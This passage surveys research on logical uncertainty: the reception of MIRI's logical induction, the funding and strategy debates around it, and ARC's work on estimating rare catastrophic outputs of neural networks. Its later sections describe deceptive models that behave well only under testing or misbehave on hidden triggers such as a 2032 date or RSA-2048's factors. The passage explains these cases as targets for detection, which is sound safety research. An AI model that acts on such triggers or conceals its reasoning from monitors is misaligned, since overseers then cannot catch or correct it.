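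Demski and Garrabrant also connect logical uncertainty to the problem of trusting a more capable successor. The betting argument for Bayesian updating shows that an agent that learns in any other way may act on Monday against its own plans for Tuesday. Emmy cannot be a perfect Bayesian, so she needs another reason to trust her future self. If she trusts it because she trusts every output of her own reasoning, Löb's theorem makes her inconsistent. If she trusts it without a reason, she may put off a task forever, because she can always do it later. The results they could cite for avoiding both failures covered only limited kinds of agent, such as one that aims for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

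## How far did interest fall after 2016, and why?

Logical induction had a warm reception outside MIRI in its first weeks. On September 19, 2016, Yuan introduced it to mathematicians on the group blog n-Category Café. In October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that the logical induction paper addressed a question his readers kept raising in the comments (*Stuff That's Happened*, 2016). He hoped mathematicians, logicians, economists and AI researchers would give it the attention it deserved.

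People at MIRI had modest expectations. When MIRI (2016) took questions on an online forum that month, one person who answered compared logical induction with AIXI, an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions. The respondent gave a 70% chance that, among machine-learning researchers who found AIXI useful and spent a couple of hours on logical induction, at least 40% would find it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. The respondent thought researchers who had no use for Solomonoff induction would probably have no use for logical induction either.

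### The evidence for a decline

The most direct measure of interest would be a yearly count of papers that cite *Logical Induction*. Lists of open problems are a weaker measure, because each reflects the interests of whoever compiled it. Recent lists suggest that researchers still treat logical uncertainty as background knowledge, but few now propose it as a research topic.

In September 2026, the mathematician Lionel Levine's *Math for AI Safety* invited other mathematicians to work on AI safety, with a survey and eight problems. One paragraph of it explains that an AI agent may need some degree of confidence about what an unfamiliar program will do before it can prove anything, and presents logical induction as one way to get it. None of the eight problems involves further work on logical induction. Six concern trained neural networks, and a seventh is how to recover an agent's model of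 the world from its behaviour.

The remaining problem comes from a related part of MIRI's old programme. Löb's theorem lets two programs that can read each other's code cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Levine asks how long the proofs must be when the programs can search only for proofs up to a fixed length. The answer is a number, and someone could start by computing small cases. The next calculation is less obvious for logical inductors, because the known theorems mostly describe their behaviour in the limit.

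The eight problems are a selection from a larger online collection. In the post announcing it, Levine describes more than 100 pages of AI-generated problems in eight research agendas.

A smaller piece of evidence comes from the year before, when Kumar (2025), in *contributing to an open problems list*, asked a mailing list for problems to present at ODYSSEY, a conference on alignment theory. The topics already collected or planned included heuristic arguments (the Alignment Research Center's programme for estimating quantities without proofs) and singular learning theory (a geometric account of how neural networks generalise). Logical uncertainty was not among those named, but the email was informal and gave only a sample of the list.

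Related questions still attract attention. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for ways to estimate the chance of rare but dangerous behaviour. It also calls for logical systems that combine formal verification with probabilistic reasoning, which is close to what MIRI wanted in 2014. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that between 1 and 10 full-time staff work on its topic, which is the closest active line of work to logical uncertainty.

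Interest also fell from a low starting point. MIRI hired two researchers in 2014 and four in 2015, and in October 2016 it hoped to reach a research team of 13 to 17. Only five people wrote *Logical Induction*. In a subject this small, two or three people moving to other projects can look like a general loss of interest.

At least six explanations for the decline are plausible. They can all be partly true, but they predict different timing.

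| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| MIRI had largely solved the core problem | Work on the core problem tails off soon after September 2016 |
| The problems that remained belonged to decision theory and were harder | The same people continue under other headings, with slower results |
| Engineers could not use the result | Few outsiders take it up at any time |
| Funders doubted the programme | Money falls or stops growing first, and research follows |
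| MIRI changed course | Published work falls when MIRI reassigns its researchers |
| Deep learning drew researchers away | Interest falls gradually across all theory of this kind, and keeps falling as the systems improve |

### A solved problem with harder ones behind it

Soares had publicly listed five big open problems, the first of which was reasoning well about logical claims in the limit. In 2015 he said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In the October 2016 session, MIRI counted logical induction as serious progress on two, or maybe three, of the five. Soares added that he would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach if five years had passed without results of this calibre.

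This is good evidence that MIRI thought it had dealt with much of the problem, well ahead of schedule, but not that it thought it had finished. In the same session Soares called the result one step on a path and "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level". He also said his research priorities were largely unchanged.

The work that followed fits the second explanation as well as the first. Garrabrant's 2017 paper on obstacles, the Troll Bridge problem and *Embedded Agency* all apply logical induction or its ideas to how an agent should choose, and the five-and-ten problem and logical counterfactuals are still unsolved. The main exception is the untrollable prior of January 2018, which concerned belief rather than choice. Others from the same circle moved to related subjects. Levine cites a 2019 paper and a 2022 paper by Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, on programs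 that read each other's code. He also cites Eisenstat's later theory of "condensation", about how an agent's concepts form out of its predictions.

Counting papers on "logical uncertainty" would exaggerate the fall in effort, because some of the same people were working on its consequences under other names. That work also had a less receptive audience. In October 2016 MIRI acknowledged that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed its work on decision theory in any significant way.

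Neither explanation accounts for the neglect of efficiency, another problem the 2016 paper left open. Efficiency isn't part of decision theory, and anyone who wanted to use logical induction would have had to deal with it.

### What the 2016 reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy's reviews are the best record of what outside experts thought of this research. Twelve people took part, including four of the foundation's own technical advisers. The published collection, *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), includes six reviews of work on logical uncertainty, three each of *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on learning with delayed feedback. The reviews do not cover *Logical Induction*, which came out later, so they cannot directly explain its reception, but they do show the resistance its authors faced.

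One external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was enthusiastic about the study of reasoning with limited resources but thought the paper contributed little to it. The reviewer didn't see why the conditions in the definition were the right ones or, for example, why anyone should care about a sequence of sentences in which each implies the next. The algorithm's running time was doubly exponential. Someone who had to act early would also have no assurance that the current probability was near its final value, and the reviewer suspected that no program could calculate how near it was.

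The second external reviewer asked for natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not. Soares agreed that the lack of such examples was a weakness, but he was not persuaded by the objection about running time. Existing theories of ideal induction were uncomputable, so he considered a doubly exponential algorithm progress mainly because a computer could in principle run it.

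An internal reviewer questioned whether inductive coherence had anything to do with safety. A system that misses some pattern can be safe if it is well calibrated and stays unsure about what it can't prove. But an inductively coherent system might be dangerous, because the definition allows it to be certain of an unproved claim as long as it would correct itself with more computing time.

The reviewer preferred to study a fixed system that people actually use, such as Q-learning, a standard method for training a program by reward. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good its situation is, and the same flaw might appear as overconfidence in a system that reasons. Researchers had recently found a variant, double Q-learning, that corrects the bias, and it improved performance in modern systems. The reviewer considered this an example of good research on the topic. Soares agreed that such work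 was worth doing but thought the machine-learning community would do it without MIRI.

The paper on delayed feedback fared worse. One external reviewer found gaps in the proof of its main theorem but suspected that the authors could repair them. Jessica Taylor, a co-author, then published clarifications. The same reviewer thought it nearly self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when studying a problem that arises from limited computing power. Another reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares mostly agreed with the second review, including its view that the result added little to existing knowledge.

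The internal review of this paper contains the best argument in the set for studying logical uncertainty. Suppose an engineer worries that a model is wrong about the world in some way she hasn't thought of. She can switch to a family of models so flexible that it probably contains the truth. Finding the right model in that family takes too much computation, so she has to use shortcuts that have no guarantees. A theory of logical uncertainty might restore some guarantees by describing the error that comes from not finishing the calculation. The reviewer doubted that a very flexible family always contains the truth and preferred to build systems that tolerate a wrong model, but still thought that someone should pursue the theory.

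Both internal reviewers rated the paper they reviewed between "less promising than usual" and having no special claim to relevance. Soares had expected something like this. Before the reviews began, he gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance of a good external verdict, 60% of a "meh" one and 20% of a bad one. He gave the other paper only an 8% chance of a good verdict.

Most of these objections also apply to *Logical Induction*, since its guarantees also concern the limit and its algorithm is also far too slow to use. But the internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had noticed MIRI's remark that the two kinds of good reasoning were hard to reconcile, and could imagine being more excited if work on that problem led somewhere, as it did a few months later with *Logical Induction*.

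Some readers did not think there was a problem to solve. In a comment under Aaronson's post, Matt Leifer argued that the Dutch book argument never required logical omniscience. He read it as telling people to refuse bets they *believe* are sure to lose. On this reading, a mathematician who does not know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can rationally bet on it. Leifer accepted that this weakens probability theory, because P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) would hold only for someone who believes that A and B exclude each other. He thought this was realistic. Someone may be sure, for example, that the next car cannot be both red and green, and then see a red one with green stripes.

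Under Leifer's reading, logical uncertainty is not irrational, but the reading, like Hacking's 1967 proposal, does not say which probability to assign. Another commenter replied that MIRI wanted to prove things about AI systems and so needed probabilities on sentences in a formal language, where the problem of logical omniscience returns. The exchange shows that even a reader with a serious interest in probability could consider the question itself a mistake.

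The reviews and comments support the third explanation, that outsiders had nothing they could use. This was true from the start, so it explains why few people outside MIRI joined the work but not why the people already doing it moved on.

### Doubts at the foundation, and more money

In 2017, the head of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work wrote down his view of "highly reliable agent design", the part of MIRI's agenda that includes logical uncertainty. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to state the case for it in detail. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI system could be catastrophic.

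Even if this research matured, he still gave it only a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI systems, assuming little other alignment research took place. He knew of no case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, and he thought logical uncertainty might play a similar role, but this was a much weaker claim than MIRI's.

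His second reason was that the work had few strong advocates among AI researchers. MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unusual style, so he considered whether poor communication explained this, but decided that it did not explain enough. The reviewers had described the papers accurately, and other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to build a system that accepts correction, had found supporters at universities.

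He lowered his estimate to about 10% when he took other alignment research into account. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Paul Christiano. He acknowledged that logical uncertainty might be needed to make such systems reliable, but thought this unlikely.

Despite these doubts, he did not recommend ending support. He wanted some of the work to continue because it had a 10% chance of being very useful, and a grant would make a real difference because few others would fund it. He considered MIRI's size about right and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

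Later that year Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, compared with $500,000 in 2016. One of its stated reasons was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher it regarded highly. The funding explanation fits the dates worst of the six, because if it were right, money would have fallen or stalled before the research did, and this grant was an increase. The foundation's doubts may have discouraged other donors or young researchers, but that is an inference.

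### MIRI's changes of course

MIRI had begun to spread its effort before *Logical Induction* appeared. By October 2016 it was dividing its research time between the 2014 agenda and a second programme on the alignment of machine-learning systems, led by Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's five authors. Two new researchers, Demski and Mihály Bárász, were about to join the work on the 2014 agenda, but MIRI hoped that its next couple of hires would work on machine learning.

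Taylor said she chose her topics because they were neglected and because, if advanced AI came soon, there would be less time for safety research of any kind. Machine-learning systems were also concrete and so easier to think about. She said she would find it hard to think about alignment at all without thinking about how one might train a learning system to do good things using feedback. In another answer, MIRI linked the new programme to growing investment in AI, which shortened the time available, and to growing interest in safety among researchers at OpenAI and Google.

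Soares stayed with the older programme. He denied that MIRI had changed its strategy and attributed the split to new colleagues who had their own views. Both accounts may be right, but in either case part of a very small team was working on something other than the older programme from 2016 on.

A larger change came in November 2018, when MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Its published papers after that are a poor guide to what its staff were doing. Public work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, continued after the announcement, and Demski and Garrabrant were publishing *Embedded Agency* that autumn. In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017, and said its leaders were looking for more promising ones. By January 2024 it had put policy work and public communication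 ahead of technical research.

Of these changes, only the division of effort in 2016 came early enough to explain why work on the core problem slowed in 2017. Each later change made it less likely that anyone at MIRI, the main employer of people who worked on logical uncertainty, would return to the problems of efficiency and finite time.

Deep learning contributed to several of these decisions. Taylor chose it as her subject, and Open Philanthropy's advisers used it as their standard of comparison. The internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* wrote that one could study AlphaGo, the Go program that had just beaten a world-class player, as if it were a kind of theorem prover. If the program judges that it can win from one position, it should also judge that it can win from any position that leads there in one move. The reviewer expected studying such a system to easily produce stronger results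 than the paper had.

Christiano's career also fits this explanation. He wrote the 2014 report on non-omniscient reasoning for MIRI, was at OpenAI by 2016, and became the main source of the argument for training systems on human judgement. Later, at the Alignment Research Center, he returned to estimating unproved claims, this time to explain neural networks.

The 2025 and 2026 lists fit this explanation. Heuristic arguments and singular learning theory are mathematical and far from everyday engineering, but unlike logical induction, both are meant to describe actual trained networks. The lists date from long after the fall began, however, so they are better evidence about why interest did not recover than about why it fell.

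The dates fit a three-stage account, although the causes are partly inferred. In 2016 and 2017, a handful of people believed they had made the main advance and moved on, either to its implications for decisions or to machine learning. Few outsiders replaced them, because there was nothing they could run and no obvious next calculation. As trained systems improved, people who might have taken up the theory had more pressing things to study.

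### Arguments over whether to continue

Soares and Open Philanthropy's head of technical safety disagreed partly about what counts as a precedent. Soares pointed to Bayes, Shannon and Turing. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help people understand and justify machine learning methods, much as Bayesian arguments do. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field was already using. His critic wanted an example of a full description of ideal reasoning improving a working system, and Soares did not give one.

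They also disagreed about when mistakes would come to light. Soares compared an early design choice in AI to the decision, made in the early 1970s, that the C programming language would mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the length at the start. That decision still causes security holes. He feared that small choices of this kind could make an AI system very hard to align. His critic expected that if such problems were common, some would show up in earlier, weaker systems, where researchers could learn from them, but conceded that certain failures might appear only in very capable systems, for instance if a system behaved well until it was powerful enough not to need to.

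Soares also made a more abstract argument for the theory in his replies to the reviewers, where he described the whole problem of AI as one of logical uncertainty. In this description, a function takes an agent's next action and returns how good the world will be if the agent takes it. The agent has to find an action that makes the output large, but it can't compute the function exactly, so it has to reason about a calculation it has not finished. The argument shows that the problem is general, but not that an agent needs an explicit theory to handle it, just as a person doesn't need one to cross a road.

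One argument for the work has weakened since 2017. The foundation based much of its estimate that MIRI's theory would apply to advanced AI on the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of the time. But the systems Levine discusses in 2026 are neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. Nobody designed how these systems reason, and a theory of ideal reasoning now has to apply to them.

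The worry behind the theory remains, though. Levine writes that engineers can often follow a trained system's thinking only by reading the text it produces while reasoning. Investigators depended on such transcripts after AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. He adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That strengthens the case for understanding how these systems reason, but most of the mathematics he proposes for this starts from the trained network rather than an ideal reasoner.

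## Can heuristic arguments beat random sampling on neural networks?

Suppose a company runs an AI model a million times before releasing it. If the model does something catastrophic once in a billion runs, the company will probably not see it happen in testing. After the release, people may run the model many billions of times, or give it inputs that make the failure far more common. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the chance of such failures from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. ARC calls this task low-probability estimation.

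Estimating the probability that a neural network behaves catastrophically is a case of logical uncertainty. The network's weights, the distribution of inputs and a test for catastrophe determine the probability, but calculating it exactly takes too much computing power. ARC hopes to estimate it with heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a relation.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. A detector examines the model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and the three are independent, so the chance of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Estimating this by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply the results, which takes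 about three million runs. This method depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC worries most about a model that behaves well only while being tested. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, and misbehaves only if it is. To trigger this in a test, someone would have to forge newspaper articles from 2032 that convince the model, and a capable model may notice inconsistencies. With low-probability estimation, the tester would only need to randomise the details she is unsure of, such as the president's name, so that some combination might be convincing, without knowing which. An algorithm that examines the network might then find, say, three neurons that each check one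 detail, and work out how often all three would fire together.

### A first test on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on small transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) with one, two and four layers. They chose a harmless rare event, in which the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was one particular token. The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and English words, and within each distribution the tokens were independent.

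Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution to get the true probabilities. They picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 2^16 (65,536) model runs, so plain sampling would usually miss even the most common targets.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target more likely and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes some input 1,000 times as common, a hit on that input counts as 1/1,000 of a hit. One version adjusted the probability of each input token separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could exploit combinations of tokens.

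A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, split the network's final activations (the numbers from which it computes its output) into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample. It then treated the two parts as independent and paired every first part with every second part. With this pairing, 65,536 runs would give about 4.3 billion synthetic cases, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The fourth method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

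Both versions of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve barely improved on giving every token the same estimate. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, while the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

Importance sampling is closely related to red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if one can compute the correction. Training a model to lower the resulting estimate amounts to adversarial training, the standard practice of finding bad inputs and training on them. So the winning methods offer little protection against failures whose triggering inputs nobody can find.

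ARC remained interested in quadratic logit decomposition because it doesn't need to find such an input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, 1 in 2^256.

The ranking of the methods depends partly on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton's penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets only 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper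 Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Their score stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

Parulekar and Liu also tried a new estimator on the same benchmark. It estimates the chance of a rare event by multiplying the chances of successive, likelier steps. Thirty steps with a chance of one half each, for example, give about one in a billion. It samples from a distribution fitted to the network's activations, so it doesn't search through text. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this estimator beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Importance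 sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. These results make Wu and Hilton's result less discouraging for methods that use the network's internals, although both studies cover only single tokens and very small models.

### What "mechanistic" excludes

In 2025 ARC adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output mechanistically, at least as well as random sampling can. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimate follows from the structure of the computation and never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already checked.

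Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of about 1. *Competing with sampling* says that a mechanistic estimator should instead answer 100/2^n, or about 0.0001 for n = 20. This counts 1 for each of the 100 tested inputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the others, since the estimator has no structural reason to change it. If the network does always return 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation, but the estimator may not answer 1 until it has that explanation.

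ARC does not let a mechanistic estimator generalize from sampled runs, because a deceptive model would also behave well on every input that anyone had tried. The rule holds even though 100 matching results in a row are strong evidence. It also applies to parts of a network. If two neurons fire together in 100 runs, the estimator may not assume that they usually do.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one Alignment Research Center researcher's own view of the plan, applies the rule to number theory. The Liouville function is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The task is to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2^30. Suppose we compute it for 1,000 of them and the values add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic estimate starts at 0 and, on the assumption that the values are uncorrelated, becomes 40/2^30,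 or about 0.00000004. The mechanistic estimator may still choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it does not treat them as representative.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation of the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle. In the first version, every network architecture M has an estimator G. For any weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

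- G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), which is about the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs.
- G is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G must be as accurate as 10,000 samples in roughly the time needed for 10,000 runs. The logical induction criterion does not require any particular accuracy within a fixed time.

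*Competing with sampling* uses the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1 to explain why the principle might hold. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for the average output, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. ARC argues that if the difference is too large to be chance, some structure must explain it. For instance, several parts of the circuit may reuse the same input bits, in which case the explanation can include this reuse.

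The circuit might also depend only on the first 10 bits and happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can check the combinations itself. If it has time for only 512 of them, it assumes that the circuit outputs 1 on half of the rest, which is slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC claims only to match sampling in general. It expects to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

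The first version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, c, which acts as a question. The estimator has to be accurate on average over random values of c, and an explanation of limited length cannot contain the answers to a very large number of questions.

An explanation is only useful if someone can find it. Under a "train and explain" version of the principle, every training algorithm therefore has a corresponding explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant factor longer to run. The explaining algorithm is given the same random choices as the training algorithm and builds the explanation gradually as the network is trained. If explaining a network takes as much computation as training it, the total doubles, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

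### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

ARC's best result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The task is to estimate the network's average output when its inputs are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

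ARC's method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations in each layer without running the network. It uses their cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian.

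A neuron in the first layer might add 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another. If both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After ReLU, its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and its variance is about 0.34. A neuron in the second layer adds up many such outputs, and its mean is the weighted sum of their means. Its distribution is no longer exactly Gaussian, so the next ReLU step needs the higher cumulants for an accurate answer. The algorithm tracks these cumulants up to some order K and replaces ReLU with the first few terms of a series of polynomials. It repeats both steps for each layer and returns the mean of the output.

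In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) found that this basic recipe needs a correction. In a network with n neurons per layer, the covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 for n = 256. The algorithm drops terms that involve powers of these covariances. Those terms shrink quickly as n grows if the neurons are all different, but not if a neuron is repeated, because its covariance with itself doesn't shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately, and when K is odd they also track one extra number that summarises the next order. The mean squared error then falls in proportion to 1/n^K. When they removed these corrections, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

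Sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of order ε², and each run takes about n² operations, so the total time is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can reach the same error in time O(n/ε²), a factor of n faster. It is faster because it stores the cumulants in compressed form. For n = 256, there are about 17 million third-order cumulants, but the algorithm can represent them with on the order of n² values, where n² is about 65,000.

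The proof holds the number of layers fixed and averages over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for any particular network. It also requires ε² = O(1/n²), so the faster algorithm is useful only when high accuracy is needed. The proof assumes a polynomial activation function, so it doesn't strictly cover the experiments, which use ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it.

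They tested ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer, using 2^34 random runs (about 17 billion) to find the true averages. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

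Depth therefore seriously limits these estimates. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers the error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K. At K = 4, doubling the number of layers would multiply this bound by 16. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or when a network is narrow and the required accuracy keeps increasing.

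The comparison also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time. Wu and colleagues excluded redundant operations that their code performs, reasoning that better code would avoid them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling.

A test on rare events is more directly relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. Using as much compute as 5,695 random runs, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. With the same compute, sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than about one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation outperformed all the alternatives they tried until the probabilities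 fell to nearly one in 57 million.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. They adjusted the small network's weights to reduce the estimated error, without running either network on any examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's weights stopped being random as it learned.

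### Products of random factors

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends the approach to problems outside neural networks. One is to estimate how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. Each of the puzzle's k clauses rules out one of the eight combinations of values for three of its true-or-false variables. A random assignment satisfies all the clauses with an average probability of (7/8)^k, so a puzzle with 20 variables and 40 clauses has about 5,000 solutions on average. The hard part is estimating how far a particular puzzle departs from that average. Another problem is to estimate the share of directions in space that lie on the chosen side of each of k random planes through the origin.

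In both problems the quantity is the average of a product with one factor for each clause or plane. ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the parts likely to matter most once the remaining factors are multiplied in. It roughly matches or beats sampling on both problems, up to logarithmic factors. ARC's algorithm still does worse than sampling on the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s, which counts the ways to pick a 1 from every row so that no two share a column.

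### From random weights to trained ones

Deployed networks are trained, and ARC compares its plan for handling them to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the inductive step will be much harder. In a random network the low-order cumulants matter most, but training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track.

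One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution, and then apply methods for random networks to that distribution. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't think this works in its present form. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained, but it had not solved that case. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC has no non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understands, and calls continued failure to find one "a huge red flag". In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for research competitions, launched a contest to improve ARC's algorithms for random networks, which are the base case.

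Obfuscation is another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a trained model's weights were scrambled like this, examining them would reveal no more than the model's outputs do. ARC proposes to watch the training instead and record each piece of structure as it forms. This would require access to the whole training process, and ARC does not yet know how to recognise the structure or write it down.

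### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, set out further obstacles in *Low Probability Estimation*, a post from before the 2026 results. One is that properties of real inputs may be correlated. Suppose an explanation shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three together is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so studying the network may not reveal it.

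According to Matolcsi, ARC replied that its estimates only need to be as good as what the model "knows" about such correlations. He thought this was reasonable but saw little practical use in it, because a model probably doesn't know how often something will make it misbehave. He wrote that after trying hard for a year, he still couldn't explain what ARC meant by what a model "knows".

*A Mike's-Eye View* takes a clearer position on real data, though it is a general update and doesn't answer Matolcsi point by point. It argues that training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has optimised the outside world to do this. Sampling is therefore an acceptable way to learn about the inputs, as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic. Suppose an input follows a bell curve with a known variance of 1, and we want the chance that it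 exceeds 3. If the true mean is 0, the answer is about 0.13%, and 100 samples will probably include no such case. But those samples determine the mean to within about 0.1, which puts the answer at roughly 0.1% to 0.2%.

This works because we know the shape of the curve. In Matolcsi's example, nobody knows how the three properties are related at the extremes, and two cases of each are too few to find out. ARC had spent very little time on the problem, so I think his objection still stands for estimates meant to describe real use.

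Matolcsi was more hopeful about using the estimates only as a training signal. An attacker would search for input distributions with a high estimated risk, and training would then push the estimate down. But he expected it to be very hard to describe a distribution of realistic inputs that might contain a trigger nobody can identify. He also worried that training against an imperfect estimate would teach the model to lower the estimate without lowering the actual risk.

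Hilton's hardest case, which he credits to Christiano, is a model that behaves well until it is given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored. Any distribution that a tester writes down will give those factors an astronomically low probability, so the estimated risk will be too small to affect training. In his October 2025 talk, Hilton suggested that a tester might specify a distribution indirectly, such as "the inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", without being able to produce any such input. A tester could try the same with "the factors of RSA-2048". The estimator would then have to predict how the model reacts to numbers that are fully determined but unknown. No one has shown that an estimator can do this.

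Matolcsi's greatest doubt was whether low-probability estimation would work at all. He imagined giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimating the chance that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". He considered a reliable estimate clearly impossible because so many unlikely routes lead to that ending. He also noted that ARC's method had performed worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments. In the 2026 paper, a mechanistic method beats sampling by a wide margin on some networks, which partly answers his point about sampling but doesn't make the ChatGPT estimate look any easier.

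### The plan in 2026 and the bounded gambler

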